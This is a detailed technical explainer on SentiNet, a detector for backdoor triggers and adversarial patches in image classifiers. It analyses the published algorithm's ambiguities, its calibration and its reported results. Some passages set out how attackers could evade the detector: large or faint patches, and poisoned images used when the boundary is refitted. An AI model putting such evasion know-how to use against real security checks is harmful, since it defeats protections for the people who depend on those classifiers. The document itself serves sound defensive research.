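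### How large a patch can escape

Chou and colleagues examined this weakness by varying the patch's size and transparency. As the patch grew, average confidence fell because the noise that replaced it covered more of each clean image. Patches larger than about 35% of the image could fall under the decision boundary, and so evade detection, while still succeeding about 90% of the time.

This is a considerable demand on the attacker. A square covering 35% of a 224×224 image is about 133 pixels wide, or 59% of the image's width. The 3×3 trigger on CIFAR-10 covers less than 1% of its image, and a sticker on a road sign seen from a distance is also small in the frame. The limit is less reassuring where the system crops each object before classifying it, as many face-recognition and road-sign systems do, because a sticker then takes up a larger share of the classifier's input.

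The overlay test depends on the size of the mask, which a coarse heatmap can make far larger than the trigger. Suppose a 3×3 trigger in a 32×32 image touches the four central cells of a 4×4 heatmap, which are all equally hot. If the program enlarges the heatmap by bilinear interpolation and then applies the 15% threshold, the mask contains 436 of the 1,024 pixels, or 43% of the image. The noise will cover all 436, and the average confidence will fall as if the attacker had used a huge patch. The limit of 0.35 doesn't carry over exactly from one network to another, but poor localization still moves a small trigger to the left on the plot, where its high fooled rate is less unusual.

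Transparency creates a similar distortion. Li and colleagues write a stamped image as $(1-\alpha) \odot x + \alpha \odot t$, where $t$ is the trigger and $\alpha$ is its opacity at each pixel. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a trigger pixel of 200 on top of an image pixel of 100 gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. SentiNet copies 130 because it cannot separate the trigger from the image pixel beneath it. If the attacker stamped a clean image whose pixel is 20, the result would be 74.

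The copy therefore contains a faint trigger mixed with part of the original picture. The trigger may still work, because a model with such a backdoor has learned to respond to it on many backgrounds. However, the pasted region is opaque and completely hides the object beneath it, while the attacker's trigger left 70% of the object's brightness in place. This makes little difference for a small rectangle like the one on the celebrity photographs. But a faint pattern spread over half the image would get a low average confidence, even though the attack hides very little.

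An attacker cannot make a trigger arbitrarily faint. The attack success rate fell sharply when Li and colleagues reduced the contrast of their square by darkening its grey pixels towards black. Making the pixels brighter than in training had no such effect.

### The real toaster

The overlap between large patches and large objects makes it unclear what SentiNet ought to detect. Brown and colleagues compared their toaster patch with a picture of a real toaster at a range of sizes, using 400 test images for each. The workshop version of *SentiNet* points out that a large enough picture of a real toaster also changes the prediction, and leaves open what should then count as an "attack".

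In the toaster example, there is probably nothing to detect. If a toaster fills most of the picture, "toaster" is a reasonable label and the kind of output the classifier was trained to produce. Someone might still cause harm this way, for example by hanging a large poster of a speed-limit sign in front of a stop sign. But the label would match the camera image, and a person in the car could make the same mistake, so a check on the classifier is the wrong tool for preventing that harm.

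A backdoor trigger may be a block of coloured squares that covers 40% of the image and makes the classifier answer "speed-limit sign", though nobody would describe it as one. That answer is plainly wrong, and an operator would want an alarm. SentiNet gives the coloured squares and a real sign similar scores because it measures only how strongly a region influences the model. A person or an independently trained classifier would have to judge whether the region looks like the class it produces.

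### Choosing the clean set

Chou and colleagues used 100 clean images in each experiment. They drew the images at random for face recognition and ImageNet, and for road signs they gave each class an equal chance, which prevents a common class from dominating the set. The set needs a mixture of classes because overriding the prediction only on images of buses doesn't establish that a region works on every class. A trigger limited to some classes will work on only part of the set.

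If the clean images are a random sample, the standard error of the fooled rate is about $\sqrt{F(1-F)/N}$. For a true rate of 0.9, this gives 0.03 with 100 images and 0.06 with 25. Even 25 images would be enough to separate the flower from the dog's ear in the table. Precision matters more for regions near the decision boundary, but halving the error requires four times as many images, and each additional image adds two classifier runs per mask. One hundred images is a sensible starting point. Every input should be tested on the same clean images, so that differences in scores don't come from one input getting an easier set.

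The classifier may already assign some clean images to class $y$, correctly or by mistake. Algorithm 3 counts these images as fooled even if the region has no effect. This hardly matters on ImageNet, where 100 random images from 1,000 classes contain on average only 0.1 images of any given class. It matters a lot with three equally common classes of road sign, because even a harmless region starts with a fooled rate of about 0.33.

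The remedy is to leave those images out of both the count and the total. There is a precedent in how Li and colleagues define the attack success rate, which they calculate only over test images whose true class differs from the target. For SentiNet, it is better to go by the model's prediction on the untouched image, because a misclassified image can also produce a false hit. The defender can compute these predictions once and store them. The corrected rate is

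$$F' = \frac{\text{images that change to class } y}{\text{images that were not in class } y \text{ before the paste}}.$$

Suppose the classifier labels 33 of 100 clean signs "speed limit" before anything is pasted on them. A harmless region that changes no predictions has $F = 0.33$ and $F' = 0$. A trigger that keeps those 33 predictions the same and changes 60 of the other 67 to "speed limit" has $F = 0.93$ and $F' = 0.90$. The correction widens the gap between the two regions from 0.60 to 0.90.

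The correction is even more useful when the classes are unequal. Without it, a test set of 60 speed-limit signs, 20 stop signs and 20 warning signs would give harmless regions a starting score of 0.6 for inputs classified as "speed limit" and 0.2 for the others. A single decision boundary would then be too strict for one class or too lenient for the rest. The defender should use the same definition of the score for the clean inputs that determine the boundary as for the inputs being tested. Reproducing the published scores requires the original count.

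### Choosing and checking the inert pattern

Chou and colleagues tried filling the region with random noise and with a checkerboard, and they report good results with noise. Noise is also harder for an attacker to sabotage. A checkerboard is easy to reproduce, but it has strong, regular edges, and a classifier may well have learned a class that looks like it.

There is good evidence that classifiers do react to fillings in this way. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, divided ImageNet photographs into 16×16-pixel squares and blacked out more and more of them. The predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". In one example the network classified a partly masked photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, apparently because of the pattern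 of black squares. Once they had masked 25% of the image, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. They reached similar conclusions with other fillings and see no clear justification for treating black, noise, a random colour or a blurred copy as neutral.

Their setting was harsher than SentiNet's, because scattered squares form a grid that looks a little like a crossword, whereas a suspect region is normally one connected patch. Still, the result exposes a flaw in the average confidence, which uses the highest probability regardless of class. If noise hides a bus and the classifier assigns 95% probability to "crossword puzzle", the average confidence stays high, as it would if the noise had hidden nothing.

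Large benign objects would then move to the right on the plot and mix with the small triggers. The defender fits the decision boundary to clean inputs measured with the same filling, so the boundary would rise to include these objects, and real triggers could fall below it undetected. Conversely, a filling that disturbs the classifier even when it covers very little would push small triggers to the left, among the large objects. In both cases the detector can no longer separate attacks from clean inputs, possibly without an obvious increase in false alarms.

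A defender can check for these faults before using the detector. The check needs only the clean set and some masks from clean inputs, ranging from small to large:

1. Run the classifier on the untouched clean images and record the predicted classes and the average confidence.
2. Paste the filling in the shape of each mask and record the same things again.
3. For small masks, check that the predictions and the average confidence have barely changed.
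4. For large masks, check that the average confidence falls and that the changed predictions don't pile up in one or two classes.

Jain and colleagues measured such pile-ups by the entropy of the predicted classes, $H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$, where $q_c$ is the share of images that the model assigns to class $c$. If the model assigns 25 images to each of four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. If the filling shifts this to 70 images in one class and 10 in each of the others, the entropy drops to about 1.36 bits. The class that gained the images is worth examining. It may simply resemble the filling, but if the model came from an untrusted supplier, it could also be the target class of an attacker who trained the model to recognise the inert pattern.

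A defender can also usefully record the share of clean images that keep their original prediction under the filling. This share measures the effect of covering more directly than average confidence does, because a confident wrong prediction does not raise it. The published method does not include this measure, so a defender who uses it instead of average confidence has to test the modified detector.

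If a filling fails the check, the simplest response is to try another, such as noise with less contrast. Jain and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by retraining the ResNet with half of each image's squares removed at random, but retraining gives up SentiNet's advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged. They had a neater solution for vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes an image as separate squares. The program can leave out the squares under the mask, so it needs no filling. A convolutional network has to receive a complete image, so SentiNet's defender has to choose a filling.

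## Fitting the decision boundary

The overlay test turns each region into a point on the plot. SentiNet fits a curve to the points from clean inputs and treats points well beyond it as attacks. The simplest rule would be a pair of fixed limits, such as a fooled rate above 0.5 and an average confidence above 0.8, but Chou and colleagues decided against this because it is hard to know where to set the limits or which measure should get more weight.

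### Why SentiNet uses only clean inputs

In the face-recognition experiment, a parabola easily separated the clean inputs from the attacks. Chou and colleagues point out that a standard two-class method, such as a support vector machine, could have learned this boundary. But that method would have needed examples of attacks, and a defender who has just obtained a model does not have the trigger needed to make them.

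If the defender trained on adversarial patches they had made, the boundary would depend on how strong those patches happened to be. Suppose the patches have fooled rates above 0.9 and small clean regions have rates below 0.1. A two-class method might put the boundary near 0.5, and would then accept a weak trigger with a fooled rate of 0.4. A boundary just above the clean points would catch it. Lovisotto and colleagues give much the same explanation for the design. The defender's own patches are still useful for testing the finished boundary.

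The boundary identifies unusual inputs, which are not always malicious, so it can wrongly flag a harmless photograph that is unlike any in the clean sample.

A method that learns from only one group is usually called a one-class classifier. Vakanski's university lecture *Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2024) calls SentiNet's version a binary classifier, which is true of its output but not of its training data. The workshop version of *SentiNet* uses the term "one-class classifier" but omits the curve and Algorithm 4, so an implementer needs the preprint.

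### Which measure goes on which axis

Algorithm 4 calls the two measures $x$ and $y$ but doesn't specify which is which. The preprint places attacks at the top right of the plot, but attacks score high on both measures, so this position fits either assignment. Vakanski reads the published plot as having average confidence on the horizontal axis and the number of fooled images on the vertical axis. These axes are consistent with the description of the curve fit, which takes the highest $y$ in each interval of $x$, because a clean input looks suspicious when the number of fooled images is high.

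One passage in an earlier version of *SentiNet* instead describes building the face-recognition boundary from the clean points with the highest confidence scores. This could mean dividing the fooled rate into intervals and taking the highest average confidence in each. Both methods trace the upper right edge of the clean points, but they select different points and so give different curves. The examples below use intervals of average confidence.

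### Fitting the curve

The algorithm starts with a set $B$ of points from clean inputs. The defender produces each point by treating a clean image as a suspicious input and running it through the whole procedure, from the heatmap to the inert pattern.

It isn't clear which images Chou and colleagues used to fit the curve. The caption of their example plot mentions 400 data points but describes them as the benign test images, and the test set in that experiment had only 100 images. They also measured the false positive rate on 400 benign images. If they fitted the curve to those same images, the measured rate would be somewhat too low, because the curve would fit them better than new images.

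A new implementation should use separate images for pasting, for fitting and for measuring errors. Lovisotto and colleagues used 100 benign images to fit the boundary and 100 test images for pasting. Separate sets also prevent a small error that occurs when SentiNet pastes a region back onto the image it came from. The result is the original image, which always counts as fooled.

The next step is to divide the horizontal axis into intervals and keep the point with the highest fooled rate in each. For example, if the interval from 0.8 to 1.0 contains (0.82, 0.03), (0.90, 0.08) and (0.97, 0.01), the algorithm keeps (0.90, 0.08). Suppose that four intervals of width 0.2 give these maxima:

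$$(0.3,\,0.70),\quad (0.5,\,0.42),\quad (0.7,\,0.20),\quad (0.9,\,0.08).$$

The fooled rate falls from left to right because the large regions lie on the left.

Least squares then chooses the curve that minimizes the sum of squared vertical gaps between the curve and these maxima. For a parabola the result is

$$f(c) = 1.284 - 2.24c + c^2,$$

where $c$ is the average confidence. At the four maxima, the curve has heights of 0.702, 0.414, 0.206 and 0.078, so it misses none of them by more than 0.006. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a parabola has three adjustable coefficients and there are only four points.

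*SentiNet* refers to non-linear least squares but doesn't specify the number of intervals or a formula for the curve. Fitting a curve such as $ae^{-bc}$ would need a non-linear solver, but fitting a parabola doesn't, since its coefficients enter the formula linearly.

Some clean points will normally lie above the curve. A least-squares fit runs through the middle of the maxima, so some of them lie slightly above it unless the fit is perfect. Other clean points can lie above the curve because it falls within each interval. For example, the point (0.38, 0.68) is lower than its interval's maximum of 0.70, but the curve has dropped to 0.58 there. SentiNet would flag these clean inputs if it raised an alarm for every point above the curve, so it allows points to lie a certain distance beyond the curve, called the tolerance in this section. In the published plots, a solid line shows the curve and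 a dashed line shows the limit with the tolerance added.

### Measuring the distance

SentiNet uses the shortest straight-line distance from a point to the curve. For a region at $(c_0, F_0)$, this is

$$d = \min_c \sqrt{(c - c_0)^2 + (f(c) - F_0)^2}.$$

Chou and colleagues compute the minimum distance with COBYLA (Constrained Optimization by Linear Approximation). COBYLA evaluates the distance at a few nearby points, fits a linear approximation to the results, and takes a limited step towards a lower value. It repeats this with smaller and smaller steps, without using derivatives. For a single curve on a two-dimensional plot, it is simpler and works just as well to compute the distance at 1,001 evenly spaced values of $c$ between 0 and 1 and take the smallest distance.

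A trigger at (0.85, 0.95) lies above the curve, at a vertical distance of 0.85. The nearest point on the curve is about (0.35, 0.62), so the shortest distance is $\sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.33^2} \approx 0.60$. The table compares the trigger with three benign regions, including the dog's ear and the close-up of a dog from the overlay examples.

| Region | Average confidence | Fooled rate | Side of the curve | Distance |
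|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trigger | 0.85 | 0.95 | above | 0.60 |
| Whole dog in a close-up | 0.35 | 0.85 | above | 0.12 |
| Dog's ear | 0.91 | 0.02 | below | 0.05 |
| Large stretch of sky | 0.35 | 0.05 | below | 0.35 |

The sky region is farther from the curve than the dog region, but it is below the curve and harmless, so code has to check which side of the curve a point is on before comparing its distance with the tolerance. SentiNet will accept the dog only if the tolerance is at least 0.12. The large malicious patch from the same overlay examples, at (0.35, 0.96), lies 0.17 outside the curve, so only a narrow range of tolerances will accept the dog and still catch the patch.

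Algorithm 3 returns a count of fooled images, which runs from 0 to 100 with the usual clean set, while average confidence runs from 0 to 1. If a program measures distance without rescaling these values, a difference of one image counts as much as the entire range of average confidence, and the shortest path to the curve becomes almost horizontal. The trigger's distance would rise only from 0.60 to 0.69, but the distance for a clean region with a confidence of 0.95 and 10 fooled images would rise from 0.04 to 0.10. Using the fooled rate instead of the count avoids this.

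### Two readings of the tolerance

The text of *SentiNet* bases the tolerance on the distances of clean examples that lie outside the curve, but the pseudocode sums the distances of points where $f(x) > y$, which lie below the curve, on the harmless side. It then divides the sum by the total number of points in $B$, including those whose distances it left out.

Swapping the axes doesn't resolve the conflict, because the curve falls from left to right. A point below the curve is also to its left, so the condition selects the harmless side either way.

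Suppose that $B$ contains 100 points. Five lie above the curve, at distances of 0.002, 0.004, 0.024, 0.05 and 0.07, which total 0.15. The other 95 lie below it at an average distance of 0.20, for a total of 19. The table shows the tolerance calculated in three ways: as the text describes, as the pseudocode describes, and with a compromise that corrects the condition but still divides by all 100 points. The weak trigger is at (0.85, 0.30), where a trigger might land if the mask cut off part of its pattern.

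| Calculation | Tolerance | Clean points flagged | Whole dog (0.12) | Weak trigger (0.17) | Small trigger (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: 0.15 / 5 | 0.03 | 2 of 100 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Corrected condition only: 0.15 / 100 | 0.0015 | 5 of 100 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Pseudocode as printed: 19 / 100 | 0.19 | 0 of 100 | accepted | missed | flagged |

All three catch the strong trigger, so an experiment with strong triggers might not reveal the problem. The choice matters for borderline inputs.

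With the pseudocode as printed, the tolerance would increase if clean regions became more harmless and moved farther below the curve, so SentiNet would miss more attacks. Dividing the outliers' total distance by the number of all points makes the tolerance too small to have much effect. Adding 900 harmless inputs below the curve would reduce it from 0.0015 to 0.00015, even if the outliers stayed the same. The mean distance of the outliers avoids both faults and agrees with the text, so it is the best choice for someone who wants to follow the published method. SentiNet would still flag some of the clean outliers, because some of their distances would normally exceed the mean.

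The pseudocode also passes the coordinates to COBYLA in reverse order, as $(y, x)$. This may be the order in which the original function took its arguments. If a program reverses the point's coordinates but not the curve's, the trigger's distance rises only from 0.60 to 0.62, but the distance of the dog's ear rises from 0.05 to 0.14.

The published description doesn't make clear which calculation produced the original results. *BackdoorBench*, SCLBD's public collection of backdoor attacks and defences, includes a later implementation of SentiNet, but this can only show how its developers interpreted the algorithm, not what Chou and colleagues ran.

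### Choosing the false positive rate directly

A defender who doesn't need to reproduce the original scores can avoid these ambiguities by choosing a false positive rate and deriving the tolerance from it. The defender gives each point a signed distance from the curve, positive above it and negative below, then sets the tolerance at a high quantile of the signed distances for clean inputs that weren't used to fit the curve.

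Conformal prediction gives an exact rule for choosing the quantile. With $n$ fresh inputs and a target false positive rate of $\alpha$, the defender sorts the signed distances from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. SentiNet raises an alarm for anything larger. If future clean inputs come from the same source as the fresh ones, the expected false positive rate is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, so a poor curve will miss more attacks but won't break it. Xiang, Xiong and Li, in *CBD*, apply conformal prediction to a detector that inspects whole classifiers for backdoors. The same principle works for single inputs.

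Suppose 100 fresh inputs give the same distances as the 100 points above. For a target of 5%, $k$ is 96, so the tolerance is the fifth-largest value, 0.002. For a target of 1%, $k$ is 100, so the tolerance is the largest value, 0.07. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 inputs. With only 100, $k$ would be 101, and there is no 101st value.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration samples. For a target false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points when each sample has 100 inputs, and about 0.7 points when each has 1,000. The right target depends on how rare attacks are and how many alarms an operator can check.

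An input can have up to three suspect regions, and the pseudocode has no rule for combining them. The cautious rule is to raise an alarm if any region lies beyond the limit, but this increases false alarms. If each region had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, an image with three regions would have about a 6% chance. The defender should therefore calibrate the limit on the largest signed distance among each image's regions, so that the false-alarm target applies to images, which are what the operator has to check.

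Another option is to replace the curve with a general one-class method, such as a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the clean points. This boundary can follow irregular shapes that a parabola can't, but the method flags unusual points in every direction, including those at the bottom left, where the pasted region fools the model on almost no images. SentiNet's curve has the advantage of using the defender's knowledge that attacks lie towards the top right. Chou and colleagues suggest one-class neural networks for an extension that would examine the activity of the model's neurons. Such networks could make sense for thousands of measurements per image, but they are excessive for the two used here.

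### Signs of a bad fit

A curve through interval maxima depends on very few images. Most clean regions are small and lie on the right of the plot, so the maximum on the left may come from a single close-up. If the only image in the interval around 0.3 had a fooled rate of 0.40 instead of 0.70, the refitted curve would pass through 0.42 there, and SentiNet would flag many harmless close-ups. The defender can check this by fitting the curve to two random halves of the clean points. If the two curves are very different, the defender needs more images, especially ones with large objects. Using a high percentile in each interval instead of the maximum also makes the curve more stable, provided each interval has enough points.

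The curve can also be unreliable outside the range of the data. In the worked example, the clean maxima lie at confidences from 0.3 to 0.9. Below a confidence of about 0.13, the parabola rises above 1, so no fooled rate can exceed it and SentiNet can't flag anything there. A parabola can also turn upwards on the right. If the last maximum were 0.20 instead of 0.08, the curve would start to rise again at a confidence of about 0.85, making the detector more lenient where small triggers lie. A curve that can only fall or stay level avoids this upturn.

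The clean inputs used for calibration also have to resemble those in use. Calibrating SentiNet on sharp photographs and then running it on blurred video may produce a very different false positive rate. Chou and colleagues kept the settings from their ImageNet experiment when they tested video of a banana, and the false positive rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8%. The change of images is a likely cause, though all the frames came from one scene and the paper mentions a checkerboard as the inert pattern for this test. In use, a defender can compare the average confidences of incoming images with those from calibration. If many fall outside the original range, the boundary needs refitting. Checking false positives separately for each predicted class is also useful, because the rate for one class may be much higher than an overall rate of 5%.

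Images from the live system would be the most realistic material for refitting, but one of them might contain a trigger. Suppose such an image produces a point at (0.9, 0.95), which replaces the maximum at (0.9, 0.08). The refitted parabola bends upwards on the right, and the trigger at (0.85, 0.95) is then 0.06 from the curve instead of 0.60. With a tolerance of 0.07, SentiNet would miss it. Only a few images determine the curve, so a person can check each of them before the detector goes into use.

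## Results in the original evaluation

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three networks published by other researchers: a face-recognition network with a trojan, a road-sign detector with a backdoor from poisoned training data, and an unmodified ImageNet classifier. In the tests below, they added the trigger or patch to existing image files. The brackets after each rate give its 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the counts reasonably well.

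| Experiment | Attacks that worked | Caught | True positive rate | Clean inputs flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, random noise | 368 of 400 | 365 | 99.2% (98–100) | 1 of 400 | 0.3% (0–1) |
| Faces, checkerboard | 368 of 400 | 365 | 99.2% (98–100) | 2 of 400 | 0.5% (0–2) |
| Road signs | 134 of 145 | 114 | 85.1% (78–90) | 19 of 145 | 13.1% (9–20) |
| ImageNet, one patch | 338 of 400 | 333 | 98.5% (97–99) | 19 of 400 | 4.8% (3–7) |
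| ImageNet, two patches | 369 of 400 | 366 | 99.2% (98–100) | 19 of 400 | 4.8% (3–7) |

None of these attacks tried to evade SentiNet. Chou and colleagues studied attackers who do so in separate tests.

### The trojaned face network

The face network is the VGG-16 model that Liu and colleagues trojaned to classify images containing a square trigger as "A.J. Buckley". Chou and colleagues pasted the trigger onto 400 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of face pictures, and the network classified 368 of them as Buckley. The clean set was 100 images from the network's own face dataset.

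SentiNet caught all but three of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged one clean photograph. The attacks had high fooled rates and high average confidence. Most clean inputs fooled the network on very few images, and the exceptions had low average confidence. Because the gap between attacks and clean inputs is so wide, the exact position of the decision boundary hardly matters, and this experiment is a weak test of the curve fitting.

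Replacing the noise with a checkerboard added one false alarm and did not change the number of detections. This suggests that a defender could keep the inert pattern secret or change it from time to time, but the test covered only two patterns on one network.

### The backdoored road-sign detector

The second network is a Faster R-CNN road-sign detector that Gu and colleagues had poisoned to respond to a yellow flower. This type of network first finds objects in a scene and then classifies each one. SentiNet works on classifiers, so Chou and colleagues bypassed the first step. They put each cropped sign on a larger blank canvas, gave the network the sign's exact location, and used only the class scores. The test therefore doesn't cover the harder job of finding a sign in a street scene.

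Chou and colleagues took 145 stop signs from LISA, a public collection of US traffic-sign images, and pasted the flower roughly below the word "STOP". The flower changed the prediction on 134 of them. Chou and colleagues give the target class as "warning sign", but Gu and colleagues describe the flower as a trigger for "speed limit". SentiNet caught 114 of the 134 attacks. It also wrongly flagged 19 of the same 145 signs, about one in eight, when they had no flower.

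The interval for the true positive rate comes from Wilson's formula, which is more reliable than the usual one when a rate is near 0% or 100%. With an observed rate $\hat p$, a sample of $n$, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For $\hat p = 114/134 = 0.851$, this gives 0.841 ± 0.060, or about 78% to 90%. The upper limit is well below the face network's lower limit of 98%, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

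Chou and colleagues suggest two causes. The pooling layer from which they took the heatmap was smaller than in the other networks, which made the heatmap coarser. The pictures were also low-resolution, with some signs only about 30×30 pixels. Both causes are plausible, but the researchers did not isolate either one, for example by repeating the test with a finer layer or sharper photographs.

The clean set may also have contributed. About a third of its signs probably belonged to the target class already, so even harmless regions would have a fooled rate of about 0.33. If the flower works only on stop signs, its fooled rate can't exceed about 0.67. The gap between attacks and harmless regions would then be at most about 0.33, compared with nearly 1 for a strong trigger on the face network. Counting fooled images separately for each class would show whether this happened.

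The 13.1% false positive rate comes from 145 clean inputs, all of them stop signs, so it doesn't show how often SentiNet would flag speed-limit or warning signs. Cars pass many of both, so SentiNet's overall false alarm rate on the road could be higher or lower than 13.1%.

### Patches on an untampered network

Chou and colleagues tested the third network, a standard VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, with Brown and colleagues' toaster patch. They placed the patch at random positions on 400 test images, and the network classified 338 of them as "toaster". SentiNet caught 333 of those and flagged 19 of 400 clean images.

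The patch covered about 25% of each image, which is a square 112 pixels wide on a 224×224 picture. That is far larger than a sticker on a distant sign and not far below the 35% at which patches start to escape detection, so the result is good evidence about large patches. A smaller patch should help SentiNet by hiding less of each clean image, but it might also fool the network on fewer images, which would make detection harder. Even at this size, the patch failed to fool the network on 62 of the 400 images.

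In a variant of the test, Chou and colleagues put two slightly smaller patches on opposite sides of each image. The attack worked on 369 images, and SentiNet caught 366 of them (99.2%).

Two separate patches are not strictly localized, because they don't form one contiguous region. SentiNet still works because the heatmap for "toaster" can mark both patches, and the mask then includes both, so SentiNet pastes them onto the same clean images. Chou and colleagues found that the masks covered substantial parts of both patches in 97.4% of cases.

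### The effect of subtracting masks

The first preprint of *SentiNet* also gives results without the subtraction step, using only the original mask for the predicted class.

| Network | True positive rate with subtraction | Without | Clean inputs flagged with subtraction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.2% | 87.8% | 1 of 400 | 3 of 400 |
| Road signs | 85.1% | 85.6% | 19 of 145 | 34 of 145 |
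| ImageNet, one patch | 98.5% | 98.5% | 19 of 400 | 20 of 400 |

On the face network, subtraction reduced missed attacks from 45 to 3. Chou and colleagues observed that the trojan seems to work through a combination of the trigger and the original face, so the heatmap often spreads over both. Without subtraction, the cut-out is so big that the attack looks like an ordinary large region.

For road signs, subtraction cut false alarms by nearly half, which is consistent with oversized masks causing some of them. On ImageNet it made almost no difference, probably because the patch was large enough to dominate the heatmap without subtraction.

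These results justify the subtraction step, at least for faces and signs. They don't measure the effect of also keeping the original mask as a candidate. The pseudocode in the first preprint returns only the subtracted masks, while the later version also returns the original.

### The filmed banana

A later version of the preprint adds a test in which Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed toaster patch, as Brown and colleagues had done. SentiNet flagged 507 of the 541 frames with the patch (93.7%) and correctly accepted 550 of the 610 frames without it (90.2%).

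This was an adversarial patch on an untampered model. Chou and colleagues digitally added both backdoor triggers, the square on the faces and the flower on the signs, so *SentiNet* contains no test of a filmed or photographed backdoor. Every attack in the first preprint's results table was a digital edit, although the preprint's subtitle mentions "physical attacks".

The filmed test shows that SentiNet can still recognise a patch by pasting it onto other images after the patch has been printed, lit and filmed. The test is much less informative about the exact detection rate, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if SentiNet misses the patch in one frame, it will often miss it in the next. If the 541 frames were independent, the 95% interval would be about 91% to 95%. If every 30 frames contained only as much information as one independent photograph, the film would be equivalent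 to about 18 photographs, and catching 17 of 18 would give an interval of 74% to 99%.

This false alarm rate would also be hard to tolerate. A camera recording 30 frames per second would produce about three false alarms every second unless the system combined results from several frames.

The paper's text mentions a checkerboard as the inert pattern for this test, but the results table lists random noise. Anyone repeating the experiment should try both and refit the boundary for each.

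*Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (2021), which introduces a rival detector called TaintRadar, describes a similar test with a more varied design. The test used five videos of a banana with a printed patch and five without, each with a different arrangement. The network classified 598 of the 600 patched frames as a toaster. TaintRadar detected 88.6% of those 598 and flagged one of the 600 clean frames. The study has no results for SentiNet on this footage, so the two detectors' scores, which come from different videos, don't show which is better.

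### How to read the published rates

The true positive rates count only attacks that worked. This is reasonable because SentiNet tests the class that the model predicted. If a stamped face still gets its correct name, the trigger has not caused the prediction, and there is no particular reason to expect the heatmap for that name to highlight it. An operator may still want to know that someone attempted an attack. Chou and colleagues suggest, as a possible extension, that SentiNet could find failed attacks by also testing the model's second or later choices.

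With one ImageNet patch, SentiNet caught 333 of 338 successful attacks, or 98.5%. Dividing by all 400 patched images, which counts the 62 failed attacks as misses, would give 83%. Counting only successful attacks also leaves out the images on which the trigger was too weak to work, and weak triggers are harder for SentiNet to detect. Comparisons between detectors should therefore include the attack success rate alongside the detection rate.

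According to the workshop version of *SentiNet*, on average the detector caught 96.22% of attacks and correctly accepted 95.36% of clean inputs. These figures match the averages of the five rows in the first table to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, so they count the face network twice, once with noise and once with a checkerboard, and exclude the filmed test.

The first preprint had lower averages, 94.26% and 93.96%, taken over three experiments (the faces with noise, the road signs, and the single patch). The detection rates for those experiments are the same in both versions. The averages rose because Chou and colleagues added two easy cases, so the increase is not evidence that they had improved the detector.

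Counting the face network once and including the film gives an average true positive rate of about 95.1% and a true negative rate of about 93.5%. The true positive rate is only about one point lower, but the false positive rate rises from 4.6% to 6.5%, or by about two fifths. This average still mixes backdoors with adversarial patches. For a claim about backdoors, it is better to quote the results for the trojaned faces (99.2%) and the poisoned road signs (85.1%) separately, because their mean, 92%, is about seven points from each.

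Some labels and counts also contain errors. In places, Chou and colleagues use "FN", the usual abbreviation for false negatives, for false positive rates, which can be recognized because they add up to 100% with the true negative rate. For the road signs, the first preprint's text reports 130 successful attacks, but no whole number out of 130 gives the 85.07% in its table, whereas 114 out of 134 does. The same table lists the share of missed attacks as 14.83%, although 20 out of 134 is 14.93%.

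The confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of photographs. For the road signs, 78% to 90% is a reasonable range for new pictures of stop signs with the same flower and the same network. It is little help in predicting results for a different flower, another poisoned network or a trigger on another part of the sign, because Chou and colleagues tested only one network and one trigger for each kind of backdoor.

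### Photographed backdoor triggers

No published paper, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to test SentiNet on photographed backdoor triggers. This matters because another runtime detector works well on digital triggers but poorly when the triggers are real objects.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passananti and colleagues used photographs of people wearing real objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and white tape, to plant backdoors in face-recognition networks. Even when the attacker could poison the photographs of only 10 of 75 people, the attack success rate was 100% with sunglasses and 98% with the bandana.

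Wenger and colleagues considered seven defences and tested four, but SentiNet was not among the seven. The only runtime detector they tested was STRIP, which blends each incoming image with random clean ones and flags it if the prediction stays the same. At a false positive rate of 5%, STRIP caught between 11% and 41% of the images with triggers, depending on the object. They attribute the low detection rate to blending, which makes a real object faint but leaves a digital trigger made of bright, distinctive pixels visible.

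SentiNet pastes an opaque cut-out, so it should avoid that problem, but real objects on faces could cause others. Sunglasses cover the eyes, so noise of the same shape would hide the eyes of every person in the clean set. Average confidence would probably fall, making the sunglasses look more like a large benign region. The position of the paste could also matter, because Wenger and colleagues found that triggers weaken as they move away from the centre of the face. If the clean faces are not aligned with the input, the sunglasses might land on the forehead or beside the head.

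The heatmap might also miss the trigger, in which case the cut-out region could leave it out. Wenger and colleagues applied a method related to Grad-CAM to a network whose trigger was an earring, and the heatmap highlighted the face whether or not the earring was there. However, the earring was also their least effective trigger, so the attacks that are hardest to locate may often be the least effective.

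Triggers can also be objects that were already in the scene. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes backdoors trained on ordinary photographs, with jeans, chairs, wheels and chain-link fences as triggers. STRIP caught only 4% of the images with these triggers, and the comparison again did not include SentiNet. SentiNet assumes that triggers are localized, which may be reasonable for a chair but is false for a fence that stretches across the whole picture.

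A test of SentiNet on photographed triggers would have to vary the camera angle, distance and lighting. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), real objects can be highly effective triggers but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. The test should report the attack success rate under each condition, because the results would otherwise omit the photographs in which the trigger fails without readers knowing.

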